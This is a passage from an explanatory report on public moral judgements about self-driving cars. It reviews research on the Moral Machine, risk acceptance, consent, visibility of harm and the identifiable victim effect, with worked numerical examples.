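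| | Everyone else has a casualty-minimising car | Everyone else has a protective car |
|---|---|---|
| I buy a casualty-minimising car | 10 | 110 |
| I buy a protective car | 0 | 100 |

A protective car reduces its buyer's own risk by 10, whatever the neighbours do. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 100 instead of 10. This is a social dilemma, because each person gains by free-riding but everyone is worse off when all do it.

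The table covers only the buyer's own survival. A casualty-minimising car raises its buyer's risk of death by 10 in a million and lowers the total risk to other people by 100 in a million, so anyone who valued a stranger's life at more than a tenth of their own should choose it. Respondents who preferred the protective car either gave strangers less weight than that or did not weigh the risks this way. *Weighing Lives in War* found a similar gap between what people considered moral and what they chose.

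A law requiring casualty-minimising cars would get everyone from 100 to 10. Bonnefon and colleagues fear that it could still lead to more deaths, because people would put off buying self-driving cars that prevent ordinary crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that self-driving cars would save 1,000 lives a year by crashing less often, and that the law would save 5 more a year. If the law delayed adoption by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for the 1,000 lives lost.

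### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later co-wrote a much larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). It used a website, launched in 2016, that collected almost 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one scenario, the brakes fail, and the car can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

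Each session had 13 scenarios, almost all of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, obedience to traffic law, social status, fitness, gender, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. As in a conjoint experiment, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each factor.

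The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones. This preference conflicts with Germany's ethics rules, which prohibit distinctions by age. Users slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Of the nine preferences, only the one for staying on course was weaker. In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote that both of these weaker preferences seemed too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates.

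The average preference for saving pedestrians over passengers includes scenarios where the pedestrians crossed illegally, and Moral Machine users were clearly less willing to save jaywalkers. The preference for saving a law-abiding pedestrian over a passenger is therefore probably stronger than the average. Passengers and pedestrians also differ in whether they consented to the risk, which the Moral Machine did not vary separately.

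Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one combines Latin America with France and some countries under French influence. The slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three, and countries differed mostly on other factors. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where the preference for humans over pets was also weaker. People from richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

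None of this tests the social dilemma, since users judged the crashes as onlookers. Awad and colleagues did not ask them to imagine themselves or their relatives in the car, or to say whether they would buy it.

### Volunteers, certain deaths and forced choices

The Moral Machine's users were volunteers who had found a website about self-driving cars, not a random sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what societies want. They add that their users probably resemble the first buyers of self-driving cars, and that the differences between countries match known cultural patterns. Forty million decisions make the sampling error tiny, but they don't remove the bias from self-selection, because they include no answers from people who never visited the site.

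In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people, in quasi-representative samples from the United States and Britain, simpler questions than the Moral Machine's, about one factor at a time. Respondents who had to choose one group over another gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users. This suggests that self-selection did not seriously distort the Moral Machine's overall results, at least in these two countries.

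But Bigman and Gray also found that forcing a choice affected the results. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when other respondents had a third option, to treat both groups equally, 97.9% chose it. Bigman and Gray suggest that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars.

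The Moral Machine team objected to the wording because the first two options described killing one group to save another, while the third did not mention killing. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues suggest that one could equally well describe the third option as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second survey, where the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

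Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after the scenarios, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant treating both groups equally. Most of the strong preferences remained, including the one for sparing the young. Social status was the main exception, since users had favoured saving high-status people in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider. For passengers and pedestrians, the middle was the most common position. Both sides' data suggest that many people do not want a car to favour either group.

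Equal treatment is harder to interpret here than for gender. A car can ignore whether a pedestrian is a man or a woman, but if it must harm someone, it can't avoid choosing between its passenger and the people on the road. One way to treat them equally is to count every life as one and save the larger number, as a casualty-minimising car does. The wish for equality is therefore compatible with the moral judgements that Bonnefon and colleagues found, but people who hold it might or might not buy such a car.

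Researchers now also use the Moral Machine to test language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are from those of the human users. A model that ignored age would differ from them by 0.49 on that factor alone and would seem less aligned with human values, even though about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents said that cars should treat children and the elderly equally. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), all the models tested favored saving passengers, unlike the human users.

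### Goodall's case for risk management

The remaining objection is that these dilemmas treat every outcome as certain, unlike real crashes. Some philosophers doubt that cars will ever face a true trolley problem, and Krügel (2024) summarises two of their arguments in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash. Himmelreich argues that a car with enough control to choose its victim could probably avoid the crash. Many people seem to share Davnall's view. According to the review *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants in one survey wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree on a rule in advance, however rare the dilemmas are.

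Goodall thinks the trolley problem is worth keeping because it can reveal the flaws in a proposed rule. For example, a car that always maximised safety would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet to spare one without, which would punish the more careful rider. But he thinks the problem distracts from the choices that cars make all the time. A car might be 90% sure that it sees a pedestrian on the pavement and 70% sure that she will step into the road, which makes the chance of her stepping out 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. It might also be 98% sure that the next lane is clear, and it has to decide whether to change lanes.

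Risk management answers such questions by multiplying the severity of each possible event by its probability and then comparing the totals for each manoeuvre. Goodall illustrates this with a Google patent, in which a car is stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could see better from the left lane, but moving there has risks. These are some of the patent's example figures:

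| Possible event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Hitting a pedestrian has the highest severity but adds only 1 point because it is unlikely. The four crash risks add up to 6.5 points, far less than the penalty for disrupting a turn. A manufacturer could change who gets hurt by changing the severity figures, without writing a rule about passengers and pedestrians. Investigators could check these figures after a crash, which Goodall considers a major advantage over software whose decisions nobody can trace.

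Risk management can also be unfair, as when a car edges away from a truck and towards a small car. Goodall adds that if mostly poorer people own the small, cheap cars, many would see this as discrimination. Risk management also doesn't determine whose risk should count. In a simulation in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a car had to turn left across traffic. When its software considered only other people's risk, the car stopped to let another vehicle pass. When it considered only the car's own risk, the car moved to the right, away from the oncoming traffic. When it considered both, the car moved to the right and also stopped to let the other vehicle pass.

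People's choices also depend on how likely each party is to be injured. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants weighed a driver's risk of injury against that of five pedestrians. They were more willing to endanger the driver when the driver's risk was low and the pedestrians' risk was high. In one experiment, they stated how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before they would put the driver at risk. This threshold rose by less than one point for each extra point of risk to the driver. If participants had simply minimised the expected number of injuries, it would have risen by one fifth of a point, since there were five pedestrians. A rise of less than one point means that participants did not demand equal risk before protecting the larger group, but it does not mean that they counted all six people equally.

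### Choosing a position in the lane

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, studied everyday traffic situations instead of unavoidable crashes. They showed almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultures a self-driving car between two other road users and asked how far to the left or right it should drive. The car was either empty or carried a passenger.

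An earlier German survey of 1,807 people used the same task. Participants read that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that driving closer to a neighbouring car made hitting it more likely. The risk rose increasingly steeply as the gap narrowed, so the middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision. But if one neighbouring car carried five people and the other only one, moving towards the car with one person could reduce expected deaths.

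The following figures are invented. They give probabilities and expected deaths per million encounters. The participant rides in the self-driving car and so dies in any collision.

| Position | Hits the car with five people | Hits the car with one person | Participant dies | Others die | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Slightly closer to the single occupant | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
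| Much closer to the single occupant | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 11.2 |

A participant who cared only about avoiding collisions would stay in the middle, as would a selfish passenger. A participant who also considered the number of deaths would move slightly towards the single occupant. This raises the participant's own risk from 2.0 to 2.3 but lowers expected deaths among the others by 1.3. Moving much closer protects the five people even better but endangers the participant and the single occupant so much that total deaths rise to 11.2.

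In all eight countries, the vast majority of participants weighed the chance of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimising the chance. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries. Participants in every country gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily on how cars should distribute risk than on whom the cars should kill in a crash.

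The researchers also report that the social dilemma disappeared in every country. In the German survey, for example, participants who imagined themselves in the car chose about the same positions as those who saw it empty, and would accept a slightly higher risk to protect more strangers. They seem to have understood the task, because 92% of the people in a follow-up knew that the middle was the safest position for the passenger.

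### What is left of the social dilemma

The most obvious reason for the difference is the size of the sacrifice. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to consider a scenario in which the car would certainly kill them. In the lane-position task, participants accepted a tiny additional risk and would almost certainly survive. Someone can refuse the first and accept the second without being inconsistent, just as many people would enter a burning building to save a child if they had a good chance of getting out.

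But in the lane-position task, Krügel and Uhl asked where a car *should* drive, while Bonnefon and colleagues found the social dilemma when they asked which car people would *buy*. Bonnefon's respondents also rated the sacrifice above the midpoint on morality, even when they imagined themselves and a relative in the car. Part of the dilemma may therefore have disappeared because Krügel and Uhl measured moral judgements rather than buying intentions. Some of their participants may also have identified little with the passenger in a small drawing of a car.

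Small risks also look more like certain deaths when a company adds up the results for all its cars. With the invented figures in the last table, a fleet that passed other cars this way a billion times would kill 300 more of its own passengers and 1,300 fewer other people than if it had stayed in the middle. The added risk to each passenger would be tiny, but a journalist could truthfully report that the company had programmed its cars to sacrifice 300 customers. Buyers might then react much as Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents did.

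The older finding therefore still matters for how people respond to a car that its makers or the government describe as ready to kill its passenger. It is weak evidence that people want their cars to protect them in everyday traffic whatever the risk to others, and Krügel and Uhl's results suggest that most do not. It is still unclear whether they would also pay for a car that exposes them to small risks to protect strangers. Researchers could test this by offering participants in the lane-position task two cars, one that stays in the middle of its lane and one that moves over to give the fuller car more room, and asking what they would pay for each.

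## Consent: risks people choose and risks imposed on them

If consent matters, people should tolerate more danger to a robotaxi's passengers than to pedestrians, who never agreed to share the street with it. The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known estimate of the difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), concluding that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

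### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

Starr inferred what risks people would accept from past accident records rather than by asking them. He assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe Is Safe Enough?"*, he measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit as an average annual amount per person. In a hypothetical case where a million people each ski for 50 hours a year and five of them die, the risk is 5 ÷ 50,000,000, or one death for every 10 million hours.

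Starr then plotted risk against benefit for several activities. The risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit:

risk = k × benefit³

Under this rule, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Voluntary and involuntary activities appeared to follow separate curves, with people accepting about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities for the same benefit. According to Quest Consultants, this result became central to various official risk criteria.

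Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed the data and found that the involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the last point arbitrarily, since natural hazards have no benefit. Without it, the best fit for involuntary activities had risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. Curves with such different slopes cross, so there is no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. If voluntary risks were 1,000 times higher at one level of benefit, the two risks would be equal at a benefit only about five times as large, because 5.2 to the power of 4.2 (6 − 1.8) is about 1,000.

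Electricity shows how much Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks depended on guesses about benefits. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year. Otway and Cohen calculated it differently and got about $100, but did not insist that either figure was right. Under Starr's cube rule, a benefit one-tenth as large justifies only one-thousandth of the risk. With the lower figure, the same number of deaths would put electricity on the voluntary curve, even though people would be no freer to avoid it.

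Otway and Cohen thought personal control and the chance to avoid exposure were important, but they considered any numerical ratio speculative. Accident records are a particularly poor guide to tolerance when the risk is involuntary. A family may live near a dangerous factory because it cannot move away or close the factory, and the accident records would be the same whether or not the family accepted the risk.

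### What people said when researchers asked them

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations and nuclear power. Each participant rated either the risks or the benefits, said how much safer each activity would have to be to be acceptable, and scored it on nine characteristics.

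Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the activities. *Dread risk* covered dangers that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening on a gut level. *Unknown risk* covered dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. In the original study it also included involuntariness, so people could dislike an involuntary risk because it was unfamiliar. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of a later chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, suggests that people may instead object to involuntary hazards such as nuclear power because they can kill many people at once. It adds that acceptable risk was more closely related to perceived benefit than to voluntariness.

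Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What Makes Risk Acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. Participants considered much the same activities risky as people had in the 1970s. They also saw involuntary risks as uncontrollable, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.80 in size. These are some of the averages, with the last column based on the 33 people who had first rated risks:

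| Activity | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Pesticides | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A figure below 1 means that the activity could be riskier than it is and still be acceptable. The numbers in the last column don't rise as one reads down the table, as they should if people were much stricter about involuntary risks. Across all 30 activities, the published averages give a rank correlation of only 0.04 between how involuntary a risk is and how much safer it should be. The correlation for control is only slightly stronger, at −0.13.

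This is a weak test. Participants judged the current risk acceptable in two-thirds of all answers, and there were so few participants that a handful of extreme answers could explain why skiing had to become 12 times safer. They were also judging the total risk to society, whereas Starr calculated the risk per hour. Even so, a preference anywhere near as strong as Starr's factor of 1,000 should have been visible.

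The evidence on benefit is mixed too. In the 1978 study, participants accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship. However, in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed ratings collected by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and found that benefits to the individual affected how risky an activity seemed. Someone who enjoys skiing may therefore think it less dangerous, as well as being more willing to accept the danger.

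### How much safer people want self-driving cars to be

Self-driving cars are new, and the people inside them have given up control. The psychometric account implies that people will hold these cars to a higher standard than ordinary cars, and surveys in China and South Korea suggest that they do.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each participant rated how easy or hard it was to accept a series of risks from either human-driven or self-driving cars, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers fitted a curve for each type of car and compared the risks that the same share of people would accept. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

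In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and got a similar result. The table gives deaths per million people a year. The Chinese figures come from the original survey.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that half would accept from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Risk that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
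| Actual risk of dying on the road | 85 | 188 |

The ratio between the first two rows is 4.5 in South Korea and 4.2 in China. The demand was weaker for less serious harm. For injuries, self-driving cars had to be 4.0 times as safe in South Korea and 2.4 times as safe in China, and for property damage they had to be 3.5 times as safe in both countries.

In the last row, half of the Chinese participants would not accept a risk from human drivers even 80 times lower than the one they already lived with, yet they presumably still used the roads. These thresholds therefore shouldn't be treated as limits that people would enforce. Comparing the two types of car is more informative than either threshold alone, because whatever makes people state such low limits probably affects both.

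The study still doesn't isolate the effect of consent. Its questions gave the risk per head of population without saying whether the dead were passengers or pedestrians. Participants in the self-driving group also read that self-driving cars would provide everyday transport in future. They may have imagined losing the choice to drive themselves. If so, part of the fourfold demand was a reaction to that loss.

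Drivers' confidence in their own skill could explain another part of the gap. People who believe they crash half as often as the average driver would need a car twice as safe as average to match how safely they think they drive. But this confidence can't explain the whole gap, because Liu, Wang and Vincent also found one among people who would not be driving in either case. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine taking a taxi. Half imagined a taxi with a human driver and half imagined one that drove itself, both with the average safety record of human drivers.

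Students found the risk of the self-driving taxi less acceptable. Their lower trust in it explained the difference statistically, while their greater fear did not. The researchers measured trust in the same questionnaire as acceptance, so they could not show that one caused the other. Both groups chose to take a taxi and neither would be driving, so the gap had nothing to do with consent and little to do with the passenger's control of the car.

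### Riders and everyone else on the street

In 2016, Hulse, Xie and Galea asked 925 people in Britain to rate the danger to themselves in heavy traffic, both as a passenger and as a pedestrian (*Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Respondents thought self-driving cars were riskier to ride in than human-driven cars, but less risky to walk near.

Hulse and colleagues found that replacing a human driver with a computer made a car seem more dangerous to passengers and less dangerous to pedestrians. Consent doesn't easily explain this, because passengers agree to the ride and pedestrians don't, whoever is driving. Perhaps pedestrians, who never had any control over the driver, like the idea of a machine that can't be drunk or looking at a phone, while passengers lose a driver they could talk to. But the study measured perceived risk, and people can believe that a car is fairly safe and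 still resent having it imposed on them.

Ten years later, robotaxis were a normal sight in San Francisco, and actual passengers had a very different view. *Trust in the Wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 811 people in the Bay Area who had encountered self-driving cars. Of the 376 who had ridden in a robotaxi, 82% trusted the cars to be safe, compared with 43–45% of the 435 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had not. The national figure was 13%.

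Overall, 61% of the sample trusted the cars, but this figure depends on how many riders the researchers included. If riders had made up only a tenth of the sample, it would have been about 48%. That is still far above the national rate, but Guirado and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to live in the Bay Area may be unusually comfortable with technology.

Self-selection could explain the whole gap in trust between riders and non-riders. Suppose 592 of 1,000 residents trust the cars before the service opens. If 328 of them take a ride, along with 72 of the 408 who don't trust the cars, then 82% of riders and 44% of non-riders will trust the cars, even if riding never changes anyone's mind. This only requires people who trust the cars to be about three times as likely to try one as people who don't, which is quite plausible.

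Guirado and colleagues found that 45% of robotaxi passengers worried about the system malfunctioning, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists. About 55% of every group worried about unpredictable human behaviour. The researchers think watching the car perform well reassured passengers about the technology. But the gap could also arise because people who fear malfunctions are more likely to avoid robotaxis, while a fear of reckless human drivers is no reason to avoid them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and survey everyone a month later.

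In Hulse and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the same people imagined both roles, so self-selection can't explain why their answers differed between the two. Together, the surveys suggest that being a passenger doesn't in itself make people more relaxed about self-driving cars. People who are already relaxed choose to ride in them, and some may become more so after an uneventful ride.

Policies that shift risk between passengers and pedestrians can also change attitudes to self-driving cars. Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio, Texas, about rules for whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash. They used the answers to simulate how each rule would change people's confidence in the cars and willingness to ride in them. San Franciscans started out more favourable,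 but in the simulation their confidence and willingness fell significantly under rules that put pedestrians first. Attitudes in San Antonio changed less and improved slightly, especially under rules that favoured passengers.

The difference between the cities may mostly reflect who was sampled, since 68% of the San Francisco sample had a degree, compared with 32% in San Antonio. Willingness to ride also reflects only a potential passenger's view. The same rule could make people less willing to ride in the cars but more willing to let them operate in their neighbourhood.

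Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions and Support for Policies Enhancing Safety and Justice*, asked 384 Australians to rate 15 policies on how automated cars should interact with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, cyclists and people with disabilities. Policies that made these road users responsible for avoiding the danger received little support, while better infrastructure and vehicle technology were popular. Since 72% of the participants owned a car, the results do not just reflect pedestrians defending their own interests.

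### Four things that surveys call consent

People can mean several things when they say that someone consented to a risk. They may mean that the person signed up, could have avoided exposure, received compensation or had a vote. A robotaxi passenger usually meets more of these conditions than a pedestrian does:

| Meaning of consent | Robotaxi passenger | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up | Accepts the terms and books a ride | Never asked |
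| Being able to avoid exposure | Can usually travel another way | Only by staying away from streets where the cars operate |
| Being compensated | Gets the ride, perhaps at a lower fare | Nothing directly, unless the cars make the street safer |
| Having had a vote | Only if local voters or their representatives decided | The same |

These conditions don't always occur together. A worker whose employer switches to robotaxis for business travel may sign a consent form without having a real alternative. A resident may vote against the cars, lose, and face the same risk as someone who voted for them. People can also avoid a risk they never formally agreed to, for instance by taking a different route to work.

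Compensation can be especially misleading because payment for danger is hard to separate from payment for other things. Starr found that accident rates among miners rose with roughly the cube of their hourly wages, as if high wages had bought their consent to much greater danger. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself. After subtracting $2 an hour for the work, they found that risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. A miner who earned $4 an hour instead of $3 would get a third more in total but twice as much for danger. The risk would be 2.4 times as high under the cube rule and twice as high under the proportional rule, so the two are hard to tell apart over a small range of wages. Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents, so danger was not the only reason for high wages.

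The surveys of self-driving cars cover these meanings of consent unevenly. Guirado and colleagues compared people who had signed up to ride with people who hadn't, but the riders also received a benefit and gained experience. Hulse and colleagues asked people to imagine two roles that differ both in whether the person agreed to the risk and in whether they could avoid it. Neither survey varied compensation or whether residents had voted on the cars, and neither assigned any form of consent at random.

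A vignette experiment could vary all four factors. Respondents would read about a robotaxi service that is expected to injure a certain number of local pedestrians each year. Researchers would randomly vary whether the pedestrians had agreed to the trial, had a convenient route without robotaxis, and received a yearly payment, and whether the town had approved the service in a referendum. This would produce 16 versions of the description. With 1,600 respondents, researchers could compare two groups of 800 for each factor and detect differences in approval of more than about 5 percentage points.

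### Consent, control and benefit

The most informative comparison in such an experiment would involve consent that makes no practical difference. In both versions, the service will go ahead whatever the residents say, everyone will face the same risk, and nobody will be paid. In one version the company asks the residents and they agree, while in the other it doesn't ask. The residents have the same control and benefits either way, so if respondents tolerate the first version more, they must value the agreement itself or the respect involved in asking. If they tolerate both equally, consent probably matters to them in most cases because it lets people refuse a bad deal.

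Until someone runs this test, the second explanation has slightly more support. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants hardly distinguished involuntary risks from uncontrollable ones, and they didn't demand greater safety when a risk was involuntary. People who choose a risk also tend to benefit from it, which may make it seem smaller. Most of the extra caution about self-driving cars seems to have yet another source, since the Chinese students trusted a self-driving taxi less than a human-driven one even though they had chosen the ride in both cases.

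The main evidence that consent matters independently of control comes from war. *Inconstant Care* partly linked Israelis' stronger protection of their own soldiers to greater doubt that those soldiers had consented. But conscripts also have less control over whether they serve, so even this evidence does not fully separate consent from control. If a company gets pedestrians to tick a consent box but gives them no safer route or share in the benefits, they probably won't become much more tolerant of its cars.

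## Visibility: whether people react to deaths they can see

Pedestrians harmed by a risk they never agreed to may also go unnoticed. A robotaxi might hit one person on camera, while the same company's cars injure others on quiet streets with little publicity. If visibility matters, we would expect people to tolerate the unseen injuries more readily, even though they are just as bad.

Harm can be visible in three ways. *Identification* means people know of a particular victim, usually by name, face or story. *Coverage* means someone pictures or reports the harm. *Counting* means an official body records it and publishes a total. Any of these can happen without the others. In Ukraine, reporters have covered many attacks on civilians, but the count is far from complete. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024), in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, note that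 Ukraine's leading war crimes prosecutor thought the number of dead could be more than ten times the official count.

### One victim or many

In 1987 an eighteen-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and people sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) point out in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* that this much money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. People tend to respond more to a particular, described person than to a number of anonymous people, which psychologists call the *identifiable victim effect*.

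Jenni and Loewenstein listed four possible reasons for it. People know more about the girl in the well, she will certainly die without help, she is already in danger when they decide whether to help, and she is the whole group at risk. To test the first reason, they described a road accident that had injured either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Among people who rated the two cases separately, 8 thought it more important to save the secretary, 13 the anonymous person, and 64 rated them equally. The share of the at-risk group that would be saved mattered more. About half (51%) gave a higher rating to a programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at one interchange than to one that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads, while 15% did the opposite. However, people may also have preferred the interchange programme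 because it sounded more effective.

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested how much people give when they have no description of the recipient. In a laboratory game, some students kept $10 and could share it with a student who had lost the same amount. Half of the givers drew their recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and the other half drew it afterwards. The first group gave $3.42 on average and the second gave $2.12, although nobody learned who the recipient was. In a field experiment with 234 people in Pittsburgh, donors to a housing charity gave $2.93 if the charity had already chosen a family from a list and $2.33 if it had not yet chosen one.

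In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found a larger gap. They paid people $5 for a survey and then asked them to donate to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and description of a little girl gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. But in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018), Hart, Lane and Chinn observe that the appeals differed in other ways, since only the girl's had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help.

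### What survives replication

Later research found a much smaller effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment with the little girl. That attempt, by Maier and colleagues (2024), found no effect.

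These results are easier to compare as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). For the laboratory game,

d = (3.42 − 2.12) ÷ 2.18 = 0.60

The other values are approximate conversions of the published results.

| Research | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | Recipient already drawn or not yet drawn | 0.60 |
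| Small and Loewenstein, charity | Family already chosen or not yet chosen | 0.26 |
| Small and colleagues | Pictured girl or statistics | 0.9 |
| *The identifiable victim effect* | Average of 41 studies | 0.10 |
| Maier and colleagues | Repeat of the experiment with the girl | 0.00 (at most about 0.11) |

When gifts typically vary by about $2, a d of 0.10 means an extra 20 cents. The failed replication does not rule out an effect that small. But Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and the correlation fell from 0.05 to 0.002.

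Hart and colleagues ran two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, and found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. The first experiment also measured support for government aid to poor single mothers, which is closer to tolerance for a risky technology than a donation is. They had expected the story of one mother to lower this support. In earlier research, Americans who read about one poor person supported welfare less than those who read about poverty in general, perhaps because people blame the victim more readily when they read about a single case.

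Identifying victims affects people's feelings more clearly than their donations. In a series of experiments, *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that it made people more emotional but not more willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from parents to their child made people more emotional but less willing to donate.

Very little of the effect on donations has held up. The meta-analysis found it mainly for a single victim, or in fundraising appeals with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for the situation. Small and Loewenstein's finding about recipients already drawn or chosen may also hold, since none of these replications repeated that design.

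A victim's nationality may matter more than whether the victim is identified. In 2019, researchers asked 1,835 Americans how much of $5 they would give to help pay for a drug for sick children. Showing a child's name, age and picture did not increase the amount. But people offered less for identified Russian children than for identified American children (d = 0.24) or for children they knew nothing about, which fits the tribal account.

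All these studies measured willingness to help, but tolerance for AI risk also depends on how people feel about whoever caused the harm. In later work, Small and Loewenstein found that people were angrier at wrongdoers who had been identified and punished them more. An identifiable company might therefore affect tolerance more than an identifiable victim does.

### Reports and pictures of civilian deaths

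News coverage can change opinion simply by telling people something they did not know. Kraitzman and colleagues showed some Americans an illustrated article about Russian attacks that had killed or injured more than 100,000 Ukrainian civilians, while others read about the war in general terms. Support for US aid to Ukraine was 0.24 points higher in the first group, on a seven-point scale. In a nationally representative sample, the difference was 0.18. Coverage can evidently affect opinion without pictures too. In another experiment, everyone read about 100,000 casualties, without pictures, and support was 0.22 points higher when the casualties were civilians than when they were soldiers.

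In their last experiment, 300 people chose which of two American allies to support in hypothetical wars. Raising an ally's civilian casualties from 0 to 100,000 made people 40 percentage points more likely to choose it. Raising the toll from 0 to 200 in one recent, concretely described attack, such as the shelling of a residential area, added 20 points. The attack therefore had half the effect of the overall casualties, which were 500 times as large. As in the Esor survey, this partly reflects the ranges of casualty numbers participants saw.

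The ally also killed civilians in the enemy country, but the number of these deaths had no significant effect on people's choices. This part of the research comes closest to measuring tolerance, because the rest concerns victims of someone else's attacks. It suggests that people can read about deaths caused by their own side's ally without withdrawing support, as both the tribal and the strategic accounts predict.

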